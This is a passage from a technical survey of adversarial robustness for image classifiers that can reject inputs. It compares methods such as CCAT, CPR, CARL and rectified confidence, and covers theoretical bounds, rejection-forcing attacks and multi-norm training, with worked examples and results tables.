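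It probably doesn't hold that widely. Accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% across three datasets when the attacker knew the method but not the secret rounding. The reduction doesn't strictly apply to a secret of this kind, because the classifier's search would use the secret and could find wrong answers that get accepted but that the attacker can't find. Kaul and colleagues' guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the network's features behave near each image.

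### Threat models outside the theorem

Tramèr's theorem applies to one metric at a time, so for a detector that resists attacks in two norms, it gives a separate classifier for each norm but no single classifier for both. Suppose a detector resists L-infinity changes of up to 0.03 and L1 changes of up to 24. If an attacker uses half of the L-infinity budget and the defender searches half of the L1 budget, together they can shift every value by 0.015 and then twelve values by almost 1.0. The combined change has an L1 size of about 58 and an L-infinity size of about 1. This exceeds both budgets, so the detector may accept a wrong answer there.

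The theorem doesn't cover patches that can appear anywhere in the image, because patch size is not a metric. Two small patches in opposite corners can't be covered by one slightly larger patch. For a border in a fixed position, the same reasoning gives a stronger result. All repainted versions of an image share the same middle, so the classifier can search every version without leaving the threat model. A detector robust to repainted borders therefore implies a slow classifier robust to the same borders, with no halving, although a classifier that ignores the border is already immune to this attack.

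The theorem does not apply to corrupted inputs, where no attacker looks for the worst case, or to distal examples, which have no correct class. It also treats seen and unseen attacks the same. It limits how robust CCAT could be in each norm, but not how well low confidence carries over from one norm to another.

The classifier's search requires knowledge of the threat model, which a defender facing unseen attacks lacks. Without it, the defender doesn't know which images to search.

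### Unlimited changes in a random direction

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that rejection can help greatly against a restricted attacker. The attacker can move the features that a network computes from an image by any distance, but only along a random direction or within a random low-dimensional subspace.

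Every classifier that must always answer has at least one class on which this attacker succeeds with a probability of almost one half. This is because the classifier divides the feature space among its classes, so at least one class fills no more than half of a very large ball. A random line starting from an image of that class then has about an even chance of reaching a region with another label.

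A classifier that can abstain avoids this. The algorithm from Balcan and colleagues finds the nearest training example, returns its label if it is within a distance $\tau$, and otherwise answers "don't know". To fool it, the attacker must come within $\tau$ of a training example from another class. With $m$ training examples, $n_2$ feature dimensions, an attack subspace of dimension $n_3$ and a distance $r$ to the nearest example of another class, the probability of this is at most

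$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r\sqrt{1-n_3/n_2}}\right)^{n_2-n_3}$$

for some constant $c$, provided $\tau$ is small enough compared with $r$. If the fraction in brackets is 0.9, there are 50,000 examples and 512 dimensions, and the attacker has a single direction, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. In high dimensions, a random line almost never passes close to a particular point. A smaller $\tau$ makes attacks even less likely to succeed, but it makes the algorithm abstain on more clean images.

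This result is compatible with Tramèr's. A defender who knew the attacker's direction could search back along the line, find the accepted original and return its label, so rejection would add little. Rejection helps here because the classifier must be fixed before the direction is drawn. The model's main weakness is that this direction is random, whereas real attackers choose theirs. An attacker who could move the features straight towards an example of another class would always succeed.

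### Arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker choose any test inputs, including images unrelated to the training data. In return, the learner can reject inputs and sees the whole unlabelled test set before deciding which to reject.

The learner needs the test set because otherwise it must judge each input separately, as CCAT does. If it then accepts one input that it misclassifies, an attacker can submit that input a thousand times. A learner that sees the whole test set can detect when many test inputs fall in a region with no training examples and reject them all.

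The algorithm, Rejectron, does this as follows.

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs still accepted.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share $b$ of the test inputs.

The proof assumes that the true labelling rule is one of the candidate classifiers. That rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples. So if $h$ were wrong on more than a share $b$ of the test inputs, step 2 could still select the true rule, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new examples from the same source.

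With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-q$, the share of wrong answers and the share of unmodified inputs that the system rejects are each at most

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{q}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidate classifiers can label in every possible way. The attacker may choose the test inputs after seeing $h$. For $d$ = 10 and $n$ = 100,000, $b$ is about 6%. For $d$ = 4.3 million (the number of weights in CCAT's network) and $n$ = 50,000 (the number of training images), $b$ is about 53. Because $b$ is informative only when it is below 1, the theorem guarantees nothing for a network of that size.

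The guarantee limits rejections only among unmodified inputs, so an attacker who alters every image may cause the system to reject all of them. It also requires more labelled examples. To bring errors and rejections down to a share $b$, a learner needs on the order of $d/b^2$ examples, compared with about $d/b$ when test and training inputs come from the same source. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this in general. If even the best candidate classifier is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is about 10% when $\eta$ is 1%.

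### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers studied how much the defender must know about normal data. In *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025) consider a defender who knows its distribution exactly. The defender receives many samples from one of two known distributions and must say which, but an attacker may have replaced a fixed fraction of them. Abstaining counts as an error unless an attacker is present. When the attacker can replace samples only at random positions, the best test answers if the observed frequencies are close enough to one of the two distributions and otherwise abstains. Widening the region in which the test answers reduces mistaken abstentions on clean samples, but makes it easier for the attacker to cause a wrong answer. Managoli and colleagues worked out the best possible trade-off between the rates at which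 the probabilities of these errors shrink as the number of samples grows.

Knowing the distribution helps a lot. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a stream of $T$ inputs, most drawn from a fixed distribution and some inserted by an attacker. The learner predicts or abstains on each input, then sees the true label. Wrong predictions and abstentions on ordinary inputs both count as errors, but the learner never finds out which inputs the attacker inserted.

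Earlier work showed that if the learner knows the distribution, its errors need only grow with the logarithm of $T$. Edelman and Goel proved that without this knowledge the number of errors can grow with $\sqrt{T}$, even for a class of rules with VC dimension 1. For a million inputs, ignoring constants, that means 1,000 errors instead of about 14. In their construction, the attacker's inputs look exactly like a new batch of ordinary ones, so the learner can't tell whether abstaining will be penalized.

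They also found an algorithm for rules that split a plane along a straight line. Its errors grow roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ inputs, or about 10,000 in a million. Earlier research had shown that, without abstention, an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples can prevent robust learning of these rules. The algorithm requires the true label after every input, which a deployed image classifier seldom receives.

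## What rejecting perturbed inputs costs

Suppose someone has altered a "speed limit 60" sign and the classifier in a self-driving car rejects the image. The car avoids misreading the sign but still has to choose a speed. Chen and colleagues use this example to argue that rejecting an input can cause serious problems, because a person may need to step in. An attacker who can force rejections can therefore disrupt the car without making it misread a sign.

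Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, treat forced rejection as an attack in its own right. If a system rejects a share $a$ of its inputs, the average cost of handling one is

$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

By one estimate, a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. If the network takes 5 milliseconds and a person takes 5 seconds to classify each rejected image, the average time per image is 55 milliseconds when the system rejects 1% of images and about 5 seconds when it rejects them all. Staff hired to handle the 1% would face a hundred times as many images if the system rejected everything. An automatic fallback avoids this backlog but is usually less accurate. If the network is right 95% of the time and the fallback 60%, a system that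 rejects half its inputs is right 77.5% of the time.

Lorenz and colleagues studied certifiers, programs that accept a prediction only if they can prove that no change to the input within the budget would alter it. By adding 1% of poisoned data to the training set, an attacker could cut the share of provable predictions by up to 95 percentage points on images with a hidden trigger, with little effect on other images. This attack requires interfering with training, whereas tiny changes to the input are enough against CCAT.

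### Charging for rejections

Robust accuracy with detection does not penalize a classifier for rejecting an altered image, however small the change. A classifier that accepted only the exact images in the test set, labelled them correctly and rejected everything else would score 100%. It would be useless with a camera, because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. The error measure that Stutz and colleagues used for CCAT doesn't penalize rejecting altered images either.

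Chen and colleagues fill it with a rejection loss $\ell(r)$, the cost of rejecting an image after a change of size $r$. A wrong answer costs 1. A rejection costs at most 1, and never costs more as the change grows, because large changes are harder to classify correctly. They use two versions:

- The step loss charges 1 for rejecting a change of size up to $\alpha_0\epsilon$ and nothing beyond that.
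- The ramp loss charges $(1 - r/\epsilon)^t$, which falls smoothly from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the full budget.

For each image, the attacker picks the outcome with the highest loss, either an accepted wrong answer or a rejection. The average of these losses is the total robust loss. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented images with a budget of 0.03.

| Images | What the attacker can cause | Step loss, $\alpha_0$ = 0.1 | Step loss, $\alpha_0$ = 0.5 | Ramp loss, $t$ = 2 |
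|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | an accepted wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | a rejection, with a change of 0.006 or more | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 10 | a rejection, with a change of 0.024 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 30 | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.532 |

The result depends on the loss function, which a designer may not know in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a whole curve. Its value $s(\alpha)$ is the share of images for which the attacker can cause either an accepted wrong answer within the full budget or a rejection within a fraction $\alpha$ of it. In the example, $s(\alpha)$ is 0.40 up to $\alpha$ = 0.2, then 0.60 up to 0.8, and 0.70 after that. (They also plot $1 - s(\alpha)$, which they call the robustness curve.)

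At $\alpha$ = 0, only rejections of clean images count, so $1 - s(0)$ is the robust accuracy with detection. At $\alpha$ = 1, every rejection within the budget is an error, as if the system had no reject option. The total loss follows directly from the curve. For the step loss it is $s(\alpha_0)$, and for the ramp loss it is

$$t\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha,$$

which again gives 0.532 for the example.

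### Tiny changes that make CCAT reject

To measure the curve, Chen and colleagues added an attack that searches for the lowest confidence it can reach. The table gives the total robust loss for CCAT and for standard adversarial training with a confidence threshold. The first three numeric columns use the step loss, and the last uses a ramp loss that falls linearly ($t$ = 1).

| Dataset and budget | Method | Only clean rejections count | Changes up to 1% of the budget count | Up to 5% | Ramp loss |
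|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial training | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CCAT | 0.168 | 0.172 | 0.926 | 0.972 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Adversarial training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | CCAT | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | CCAT | 0.547 | 0.629 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
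| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CCAT | 0.723 | 0.729 | 1.000 | 0.992 |

On CIFAR-10, when rejecting an image changed by up to 5% of the budget also counted as a failure, adversarial training failed on one more image in 1,000, while CCAT failed on all 277 images that had survived the search for confident mistakes. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, CCAT had been far ahead of adversarial training under stronger attacks, but its advantage almost disappeared when these rejections counted. CCAT rejected only 1.8% of clean digits, but for 99.3% of the digits it rejected at least one version changed by 0.02 or less.

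This happens because CCAT trains confidence to fall steeply as perturbations grow. With $\rho$ = 10, the target confidence for the true class is 0.91 at 1% of the training budget and 0.64 at 5%. It drops below the original MNIST threshold of 0.85 at about 1.8% of the budget, so the MNIST loss should jump between 1% and 5%, as it did.

The original thresholds, 0.60 on SVHN and 0.40 on CIFAR-10, were below the training target for confidence at 5% of the perturbation budget. But Chen and colleagues allowed more rejections of clean inputs on these datasets, which raises the threshold, and their attack can find perturbations where confidence is lower than the training target. Making the target fall more gradually should help, since with $\rho$ = 1 it is still 0.955 at 5% of the budget. On CIFAR-10, though, that setting had increased the error from confident mistakes by about nine points.

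Adversarial training doesn't ask for any such fall, so an image that resists a wrong answer usually keeps enough confidence to pass.

On CIFAR-10, 5% of the budget is only 0.4 of a brightness step, too small for an 8-bit image file to record. An attacker limited to such files would have to change some value by at least a full step. Chen and colleagues didn't test this restriction, but it would probably give little protection, because CCAT's target confidence at one full step is only about a third. Forcing rejection also works in other norms. Even changing every value by 0.4 of a step gives an L2 size of only 0.09 and an L1 size of 4.8, well inside the budgets of 2 and 24 in the original CCAT tests.

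### Rejecting when a nearby image gets a different label

Chen and colleagues' own defence, consistent-prediction rejection (CPR), checks whether an input lies close to a decision boundary. It works with any trained network.

1. Get the network's label for the input.
2. Run a short PGD search within a small radius for an image that the network labels differently.
3. Reject the input if the label changes, and return the original label otherwise.

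Laidlaw and Feizi had already proposed a version of this check. Tramèr's slow detector is another version, with a radius of half the attack budget, but it rejects many clean images. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues set the radius so that CPR rejects only about 5% of correctly classified clean images on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 1% on MNIST. Their radius is 0.0055, or 1.4 brightness steps, on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 0.1 on MNIST.

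They also proved how much such a check can achieve if the search is exact and there are two classes. Take any classifier $f^*$ without rejection, and let $f_\delta$ reject every input within $\delta\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. The curve for $f_\delta$ then satisfies

$$s(\alpha) \le R_{\epsilon'}(f^*), \qquad \epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon,\ (1-\delta)\epsilon\},$$

where $R_{\epsilon'}(f^*)$ is the ordinary error of $f^*$ under attacks of size $\epsilon'$.

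The two terms correspond to the attacker's two goals. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker must move the image at least $\delta\epsilon$ past the boundary, so the boundary has to be within $(1-\delta)\epsilon$ of the original image. To force a rejection with a change of size $\alpha\epsilon$, the attacker only has to move the image to within $\delta\epsilon$ of the boundary, so the original can be up to $(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon$ away.

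Suppose the budget is 8/255, $\delta$ is 1/4, and every image is correctly classified and at least 6/255 from the boundary. After a change of up to 4/255, an image is still at least 2/255 from the boundary, and the system accepts and correctly classifies it. A change of 8/255 can move an image at most 2/255 past the boundary, where the system rejects it. Without rejection, an attacker could fool the classifier on every image between 6/255 and 8/255 from the boundary.

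A wider rejection zone prevents more wrong answers but makes it easier for an attacker to force rejections. The best compromise is $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$, which gives $\epsilon' = (1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$. If rejecting altered images carries no penalty ($\alpha = 0$), $\epsilon'$ is half the budget, which is Tramèr's factor of two. If every change up to half the budget needs a correct answer ($\alpha = 1/2$), $\epsilon'$ is three quarters of the budget. If every change within the budget needs a correct answer ($\alpha = 1$), $\epsilon'$ equals the budget and rejection adds nothing.

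Chen and colleagues proved that no method can beat this bound in general. If images of a panda and a gibbon are $(1+\alpha)\epsilon$ apart, an attacker can turn both into the same image by moving the panda by $\alpha\epsilon$ and the gibbon by $\epsilon$. The system has to answer "panda" there to avoid a penalty on the panda, but that answer is wrong for the gibbon.

The table compares the methods by robust accuracy with detection.

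| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training, threshold | CCAT | Adversarial training, CPR | TRADES, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0% | 75.5% | 90.4% | 86.7% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 46.1% | 45.3% | 55.8% | 62.0% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 11.8% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 27.7% | 56.7% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 10.5% | 8.8% | 17.1% | 21.9% |

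The theorem explains the large gain on MNIST at 0.4. With a rejection radius of 0.1, a wrong answer is accepted only if the underlying network misclassifies some input within 0.3 of the clean one, and 0.3 is the budget it was trained on. The network's accuracy at 0.3 was 84.7%, so 90.4% with CPR at 0.4 is unsurprising. On the colour datasets, the radius is small compared with the doubled budget, and CPR helps much less.

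CPR mostly rejects larger perturbations. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, its total robust loss was 0.429 whether or not rejections of perturbations up to 5% of the budget counted as errors. But on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and a rejection penalty that decreases linearly with perturbation size, adversarial training had a loss of 0.295 with CPR and only 0.117 with a confidence threshold. If every rejection within the budget counted as an error, MNIST accuracy with CPR was at most 12.3%, compared with 84.7% for the same network without rejection. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was at most 44.4% with CPR, compared with 47.6% without rejection.

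CPR also slows each prediction, adding ten forward and ten backward passes through the network on CIFAR-10. The attacks on CPR took its search into account but had to approximate the search's gradient, so a better attack may exist. Chen and colleagues tested CPR only within L-infinity budgets, so its performance against other kinds of unseen attack is unknown.

### When a rejection is cheap

How much harm a rejection does depends largely on whose input it is. Rejecting an altered face that an impostor submits to a login system harms only the impostor, but rejecting a road sign that an attacker has altered harms the driver. Lorenz and colleagues describe a mixed case, in which an attacker hides a trigger in a code library that many honest app developers use. An app store would then send the developers' apps to human reviewers, who could be overwhelmed.

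Laidlaw and Feizi argue that in many safety-critical applications abstaining is less harmful than a wrong answer. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, build this into training by assigning a fixed cost $c$ to each rejection and a cost of 1 to each wrong answer. Rejecting an input then lowers the expected cost whenever the chance of error is above $c$. If missing a tumour is a hundred times as bad as taking a second look at the scan, $c$ is 0.01 and the system should answer only when it is at least 99% sure. With two classes, the more probable answer is wrong at most half the time, so rejecting never lowers the expected cost if $c$ is 1/2 or more.

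*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports figures for a system with no attacker. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made 708 mistakes on 10,000 test images. Rejecting images when the network's class probabilities were too spread out removed about 1,518 images and left about 174 mistakes among the rest. That is about 2.8 rejections per mistake avoided, so rejecting these images was worthwhile if a rejection did less than about 35% as much harm as a mistake.

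By the same reasoning, CCAT could still be the better choice against L0 attacks on SVHN. In the original tests, its error was 3.5%, compared with 73.6% for adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images. Even if the attacker forced CCAT to reject all the remaining images, its average loss would be about $0.035 + 0.965c$. That is lower than 0.736 as long as a rejection counts for less than about 73% of a mistake, assuming that the original attacks did not miss many confident mistakes. On CIFAR-10 at the L-infinity training budget, CCAT is worse at every value of $c$, because its confident mistakes and rejections of clean images alone give it a higher loss than adversarial training.

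*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) considers attackers who change their own features to get a favourable decision. It proves that a decision-maker who abstains optimally is never worse off for having the option, whatever the cost of abstaining. CCAT's threshold isn't optimal in this sense, because the 99% TPR rule doesn't account for costs or the attacker's response.

Recent theory, including Edelman and Goel's, often still assigns no penalty to rejecting an attack. This is reasonable when an attacker adds messages to a stream, but not when the attacker alters messages from other people. There is also little evidence from working systems. The car and the app store are illustrations, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Lorenz and colleagues measured the harm a rejection does in practice.

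### Thresholds on changing inputs

Rejection rates can also change without an attacker. Gogulapati chose thresholds with a statistical guarantee on the error among accepted images, but the guarantee holds only if later images come from the same source as those used to set the thresholds. Most earlier research on classifiers that abstain makes this assumption, according to *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024).

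A system that rejects low-confidence inputs can fail by rejecting far too many, as CCAT did with noisy photographs in tests by Stutz and colleagues. Noise from a worn camera sensor could therefore have much the same effect as an attacker forcing rejections.

The system may also reject too few inputs. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) tested 16 methods on images from outside the training distribution. With thresholds meant to accept 70% of normal CIFAR-10 images, the best method still accepted 5.7% of these images, and the others accepted more than 8%. With thresholds meant to accept 99%, no method rejected all of them.

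*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital than the training images, and on artificial shifts of increasing strength. As the shifts grew, the classifiers' confidence scores became worse at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones, and the classifiers made more mistakes with high confidence. Changing the rejection threshold can't fully correct this, because the ranking of inputs by confidence is less reliable. The paper recommends combining rejection with a method that detects shifts in the inputs or ranks them more robustly.

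### Rejection as a cover for discrimination

A system's owner can also force rejections. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) consider a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its network to give low-confidence predictions for that group, then sends them through a slow review "under the guise of uncertainty".

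The training target has the same form as CCAT's, a mixture of the true label and a uniform distribution over the classes. With three classes and a weight of 0.2 on the true label, the correct class gets a probability of 0.47 and the others get 0.27 each. The network still ranks the correct class first, so an accuracy audit would not detect the problem, but a confidence threshold of 0.6 rejects the applicant.

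Rabanser and colleagues propose auditing the confidence as well. If a network is right nearly every time on a group but reports only 47% confidence, the mismatch exposes the manipulation. Their method uses cryptographic proofs to show that the reported confidence comes from the deployed network, without revealing the network itself. The auditor still needs test cases from the affected group, because the mismatch appears only there.

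## Comparisons with other defences against unseen attacks

Several other defences also reject inputs, but unlike CCAT they learn when to reject. Others try to return the right label under every attack, by training on a wider range of attacks, retraining when a new attack appears, or cleaning each image before classifying it. Few have been tested with attack searches as thorough as those Chen and colleagues ran on CCAT.

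### Learning when to abstain

Laidlaw and Feizi call their method of training a network with an extra abstain class combined abstention robustness learning (CARL). One version of its loss on an attacked image is

$$-\log(p_y + p_a),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and $p_a$ that of the abstain class. If the network gives "panda" 0.2, "abstain" 0.7 and "gibbon" 0.1, the loss is about 0.11. If "gibbon" gets 0.9, the loss is 2.30. A weight $\lambda$ on this term sets how much accuracy on clean images the network gives up for safety.

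The training attack has to raise the score of a wrong class above the scores of both the true class and the abstain class. Networks trained against one version of this attack tended to be weak against another, so Laidlaw and Feizi switched between versions at random during training. In the final test, they ran six attacks and counted a failure if any of them made the network choose a wrong class instead of abstaining. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results, within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with those of a simpler system that abstains near the decision boundary of an adversarially trained network.

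| System | Correct, no attack | Abstains, no attack | Accepted mistakes under attack | Abstains on pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 77.1% | 0% | 50.9% | 0% |
| Abstains within 4/255 of the boundary | 62.9% | 30.1% | 29.2% | 94.0% |
| Abstains within 8/255 of the boundary | 49.7% | 47.7% | 11.7% | 100% |
| CARL, $\lambda$ = 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 55.2% | 0% |
| CARL, $\lambda$ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 35.8% | 100% |
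| CARL, $\lambda$ = 2 | 58.2% | 41.3% | 20.1% | 99.7% |
| CARL, $\lambda$ = 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 13.9% | 100% |

CARL trades off clean accuracy and safety about as well as the boundary check, or slightly better. It is also much faster, because the boundary check runs an attack on every input. But low error under attack came with abstaining on 30% or more of clean images, while a confidence threshold is usually set to reject only 1% or 5% of them. The CARL network that abstained on only 3.7% of clean images accepted every noise image.

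*ATRO* trains a separate rejection function $r$ alongside a two-class classifier $f$. The system rejects an input $x$ when $r(x) \le 0$. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1 and a rejection cost $c$, the loss is

$$\max\Big\{1 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(r(x) - y f(x)\big),\; c\big(1-\beta r(x)\big),\; 0\Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Take $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $c$ = 0.2, and suppose an attack has pushed $y f(x)$ to −1, which is a wrong answer. Accepting it with $r$ = 1 gives a loss of 2, and rejecting it with $r$ = −3 gives a loss of 0.8. Training minimises the worst value of this loss within the budget, so it also penalises rejections that an attacker forces. CCAT and CARL have no such penalty. The theory behind *ATRO* covers linear models with two classes, and using it with ten classes takes some improvisation.

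Neither paper measured robustness to other norms, but Pang and colleagues later did so for both methods, alongside a rejector of their own.

### Rectified confidence

The rejector from Pang and colleagues starts from true confidence, their term for the probability that the network gives to the true class. Their separability lemma says that when the network gives its top class more than half of the probability, the true confidence is above one half if the answer is right and below one half if it is wrong, because the other classes share what is left. Among answers given with more than 50% confidence, a system that knew the true confidence could therefore reject every wrong one and keep every right one.

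Under a 10-step PGD attack, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 53.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Rejecting by ordinary confidence at a 95% true positive rate raised the accuracy on accepted images to 57.2%. Rejecting by true confidence would have raised it much further, to 88.8%, but true confidence cannot be computed without knowing the correct label.

A small extra network is therefore trained to estimate the true confidence. It outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1, and training pushes the rectified confidence, which is the ordinary confidence multiplied by $A(x)$, towards the true confidence. The ideal $A(x)$ is 1 for a right answer, and for a wrong answer it is the true class's probability divided by the top probability. If $A(x)$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value and the ordinary confidence exceeds $1/(2-\xi)$, then right answers have a rectified confidence above one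 half and wrong answers have one below it. For $\xi$ = 0.2, $A(x)$ may be off by up to 0.1 and the ordinary confidence must exceed about 0.56.

The guarantee depends on $A(x)$ being accurate on the attacked image, which an attacker can try to prevent. Suppose the altered panda gets "gibbon" at 0.90 and "panda" at 0.06. The ideal $A(x)$ is about 0.07, which gives a rectified confidence of 0.06 and a rejection. If the attacker finds a change that also raises $A(x)$ to 0.8, the rectified confidence is 0.72 and the wrong answer passes. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because $A(x)$ is off by 0.73. It therefore assumes most of what a robust rejector has to achieve. Pang and colleagues compare learning an $A(x)$ that stays accurate throughout the attack budget to training a certified classifier, and they say about half of attacked images meet the theorem's conditions.

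The next table gives the accuracy on accepted images at a 95% true positive rate, for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two middle columns use PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts, and the last column uses the multi-target attack.

| Training and rejector | No attack | L-infinity, 16/255 | L2, 0.5 | Multi-target, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, confidence | 86.1% | 37.6% | 67.9% | 53.7% |
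| TRADES, rectified confidence | 86.5% | 38.1% | 69.0% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial training, rectified confidence | 86.9% | 35.3% | 70.2% | 56.2% |
| CCAT, rectified confidence | 94.1% | 48.0% | 68.0% | 36.5% |
| CARL | 85.5% | 30.4% | 66.0% | 46.2% |
| *ATRO* | 73.4% | 21.4% | 41.5% | 32.5% |

Rectifying the confidence added about half a point to TRADES at the doubled budget and about one point under the other two attacks. It didn't repair CCAT, which still lost far more than the others under the multi-target attack. CARL and *ATRO* did worse on the unseen attacks than TRADES with a plain threshold. (Pang and colleagues had to retune their rivals' settings, so the original designers might have got more out of them.)

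None of the attacks in the table targets the rejector. In a separate test with perturbations limited to 8/255, Pang and colleagues used five attack objectives that target the classifier and the rejector together, and rectified confidence still outperformed the other rejectors. On CIFAR-10, fooling both parts took an average L2 perturbation of 3.28 with rectified confidence, compared with 2.42 with a detector based on the network's raw scores. But an attack counted as successful only if the perturbed image's rectified confidence exceeded the median on the training set, a threshold that would reject about half of ordinary images. At a lower, more practical threshold, a smaller perturbation should be enough.

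### A second network as a check

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) kept an ordinary classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it, the verifier, to check the classifier's answers. They trained the verifier on L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 that fool the classifier and are designed to fool the verifier too. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer, with thresholds that reject about 5% of clean images.

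Every test attack targeted both networks. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the verifier failed to reject.

| Dataset | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, most of the protection disappeared when the norm changed. STL-10 was the exception, probably because its images are larger. An L2 change of 3, spread evenly, moves each value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 14 brightness steps, well beyond the 8 used in training. STL-10 images are 96 pixels wide, so the same change moves each value by only about 5 steps.

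The verifier missed more than half of the attacks, even in the norm it was trained on. A confidence threshold on the unprotected classifier did much worse, missing 99.4% on CIFAR-10 when the attack targeted it directly. Almost all of the improvement came from training on attacks aimed at the verifier, which missed 99.8% without that training.

### Training on several norms at once

A defender who knows which norms attackers are likely to use can train against all of them. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined three norms in a single attack, multi-steepest descent (MSD).

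1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Take one trial step suited to each norm, and move each trial image back inside that norm's budget.
3. Keep the trial image with the highest loss and continue from there.

The search can therefore begin with a change spread over the whole image and finish with one concentrated on a few pixel values. Two simpler methods run a complete attack for each norm, then train on either the most damaging result or all the results. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. An image counts in the last column only if every attack on it fails.

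| Training | L-infinity, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Most damaging of three attacks | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD lowered L-infinity accuracy by less than 3 points and raised L1 accuracy by 37 points. On MNIST, L-infinity accuracy fell further, from 90.3% to 62.7%, while accuracy under all three attacks rose from 3.7% to 58.4%.

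The tests included attacks that don't follow gradients, and these made a large difference in L1. A network trained only on L1 attacks was reasonably robust to PGD in that norm, but its L1 accuracy fell to 7.9% when the other attacks were included. L1 results based only on gradient attacks may therefore overstate robustness.

MSD trains on all three norms in the table, so its success there doesn't show how well it handles unseen attacks. Of the CIFAR-10 defences that Stutz and colleagues compared, an MSD network had the highest error on repainted borders, which none of its training norms cover. Results are better when the unseen norm lies between two that the network trained on. For example, Croce and Hein's fine-tuning on L-infinity and L1 also raised L2 accuracy.

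Most later methods are designed to reduce the conflict between norms. Wang and colleagues train a separate copy of the network for each norm, periodically average the copies' weights, and restart every copy from the average. Only the averaged network is deployed, so predictions require no extra computation. They report that its robustness also transfers well to perturbations not used in training.

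### Perceptual distance, variation and updates

A defender can try to cover every change that people would overlook, instead of listing norms. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, measures the size of a change by LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal signals for the original and altered images. Perceptual adversarial training trains the model on the most damaging image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. This single budget is meant to cover subtle warps, slight colour changes and small L2 perturbations, since all of them should have a small LPIPS distance.

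This defence assumes that the attacker wants to stay unnoticed. Repainted borders, ten pixels switched from black to white, and noise images are plainly visible, so the training set excludes them. An LPIPS budget also can't be converted into an L2 or L1 budget, so results under one can't be compared with results under another.

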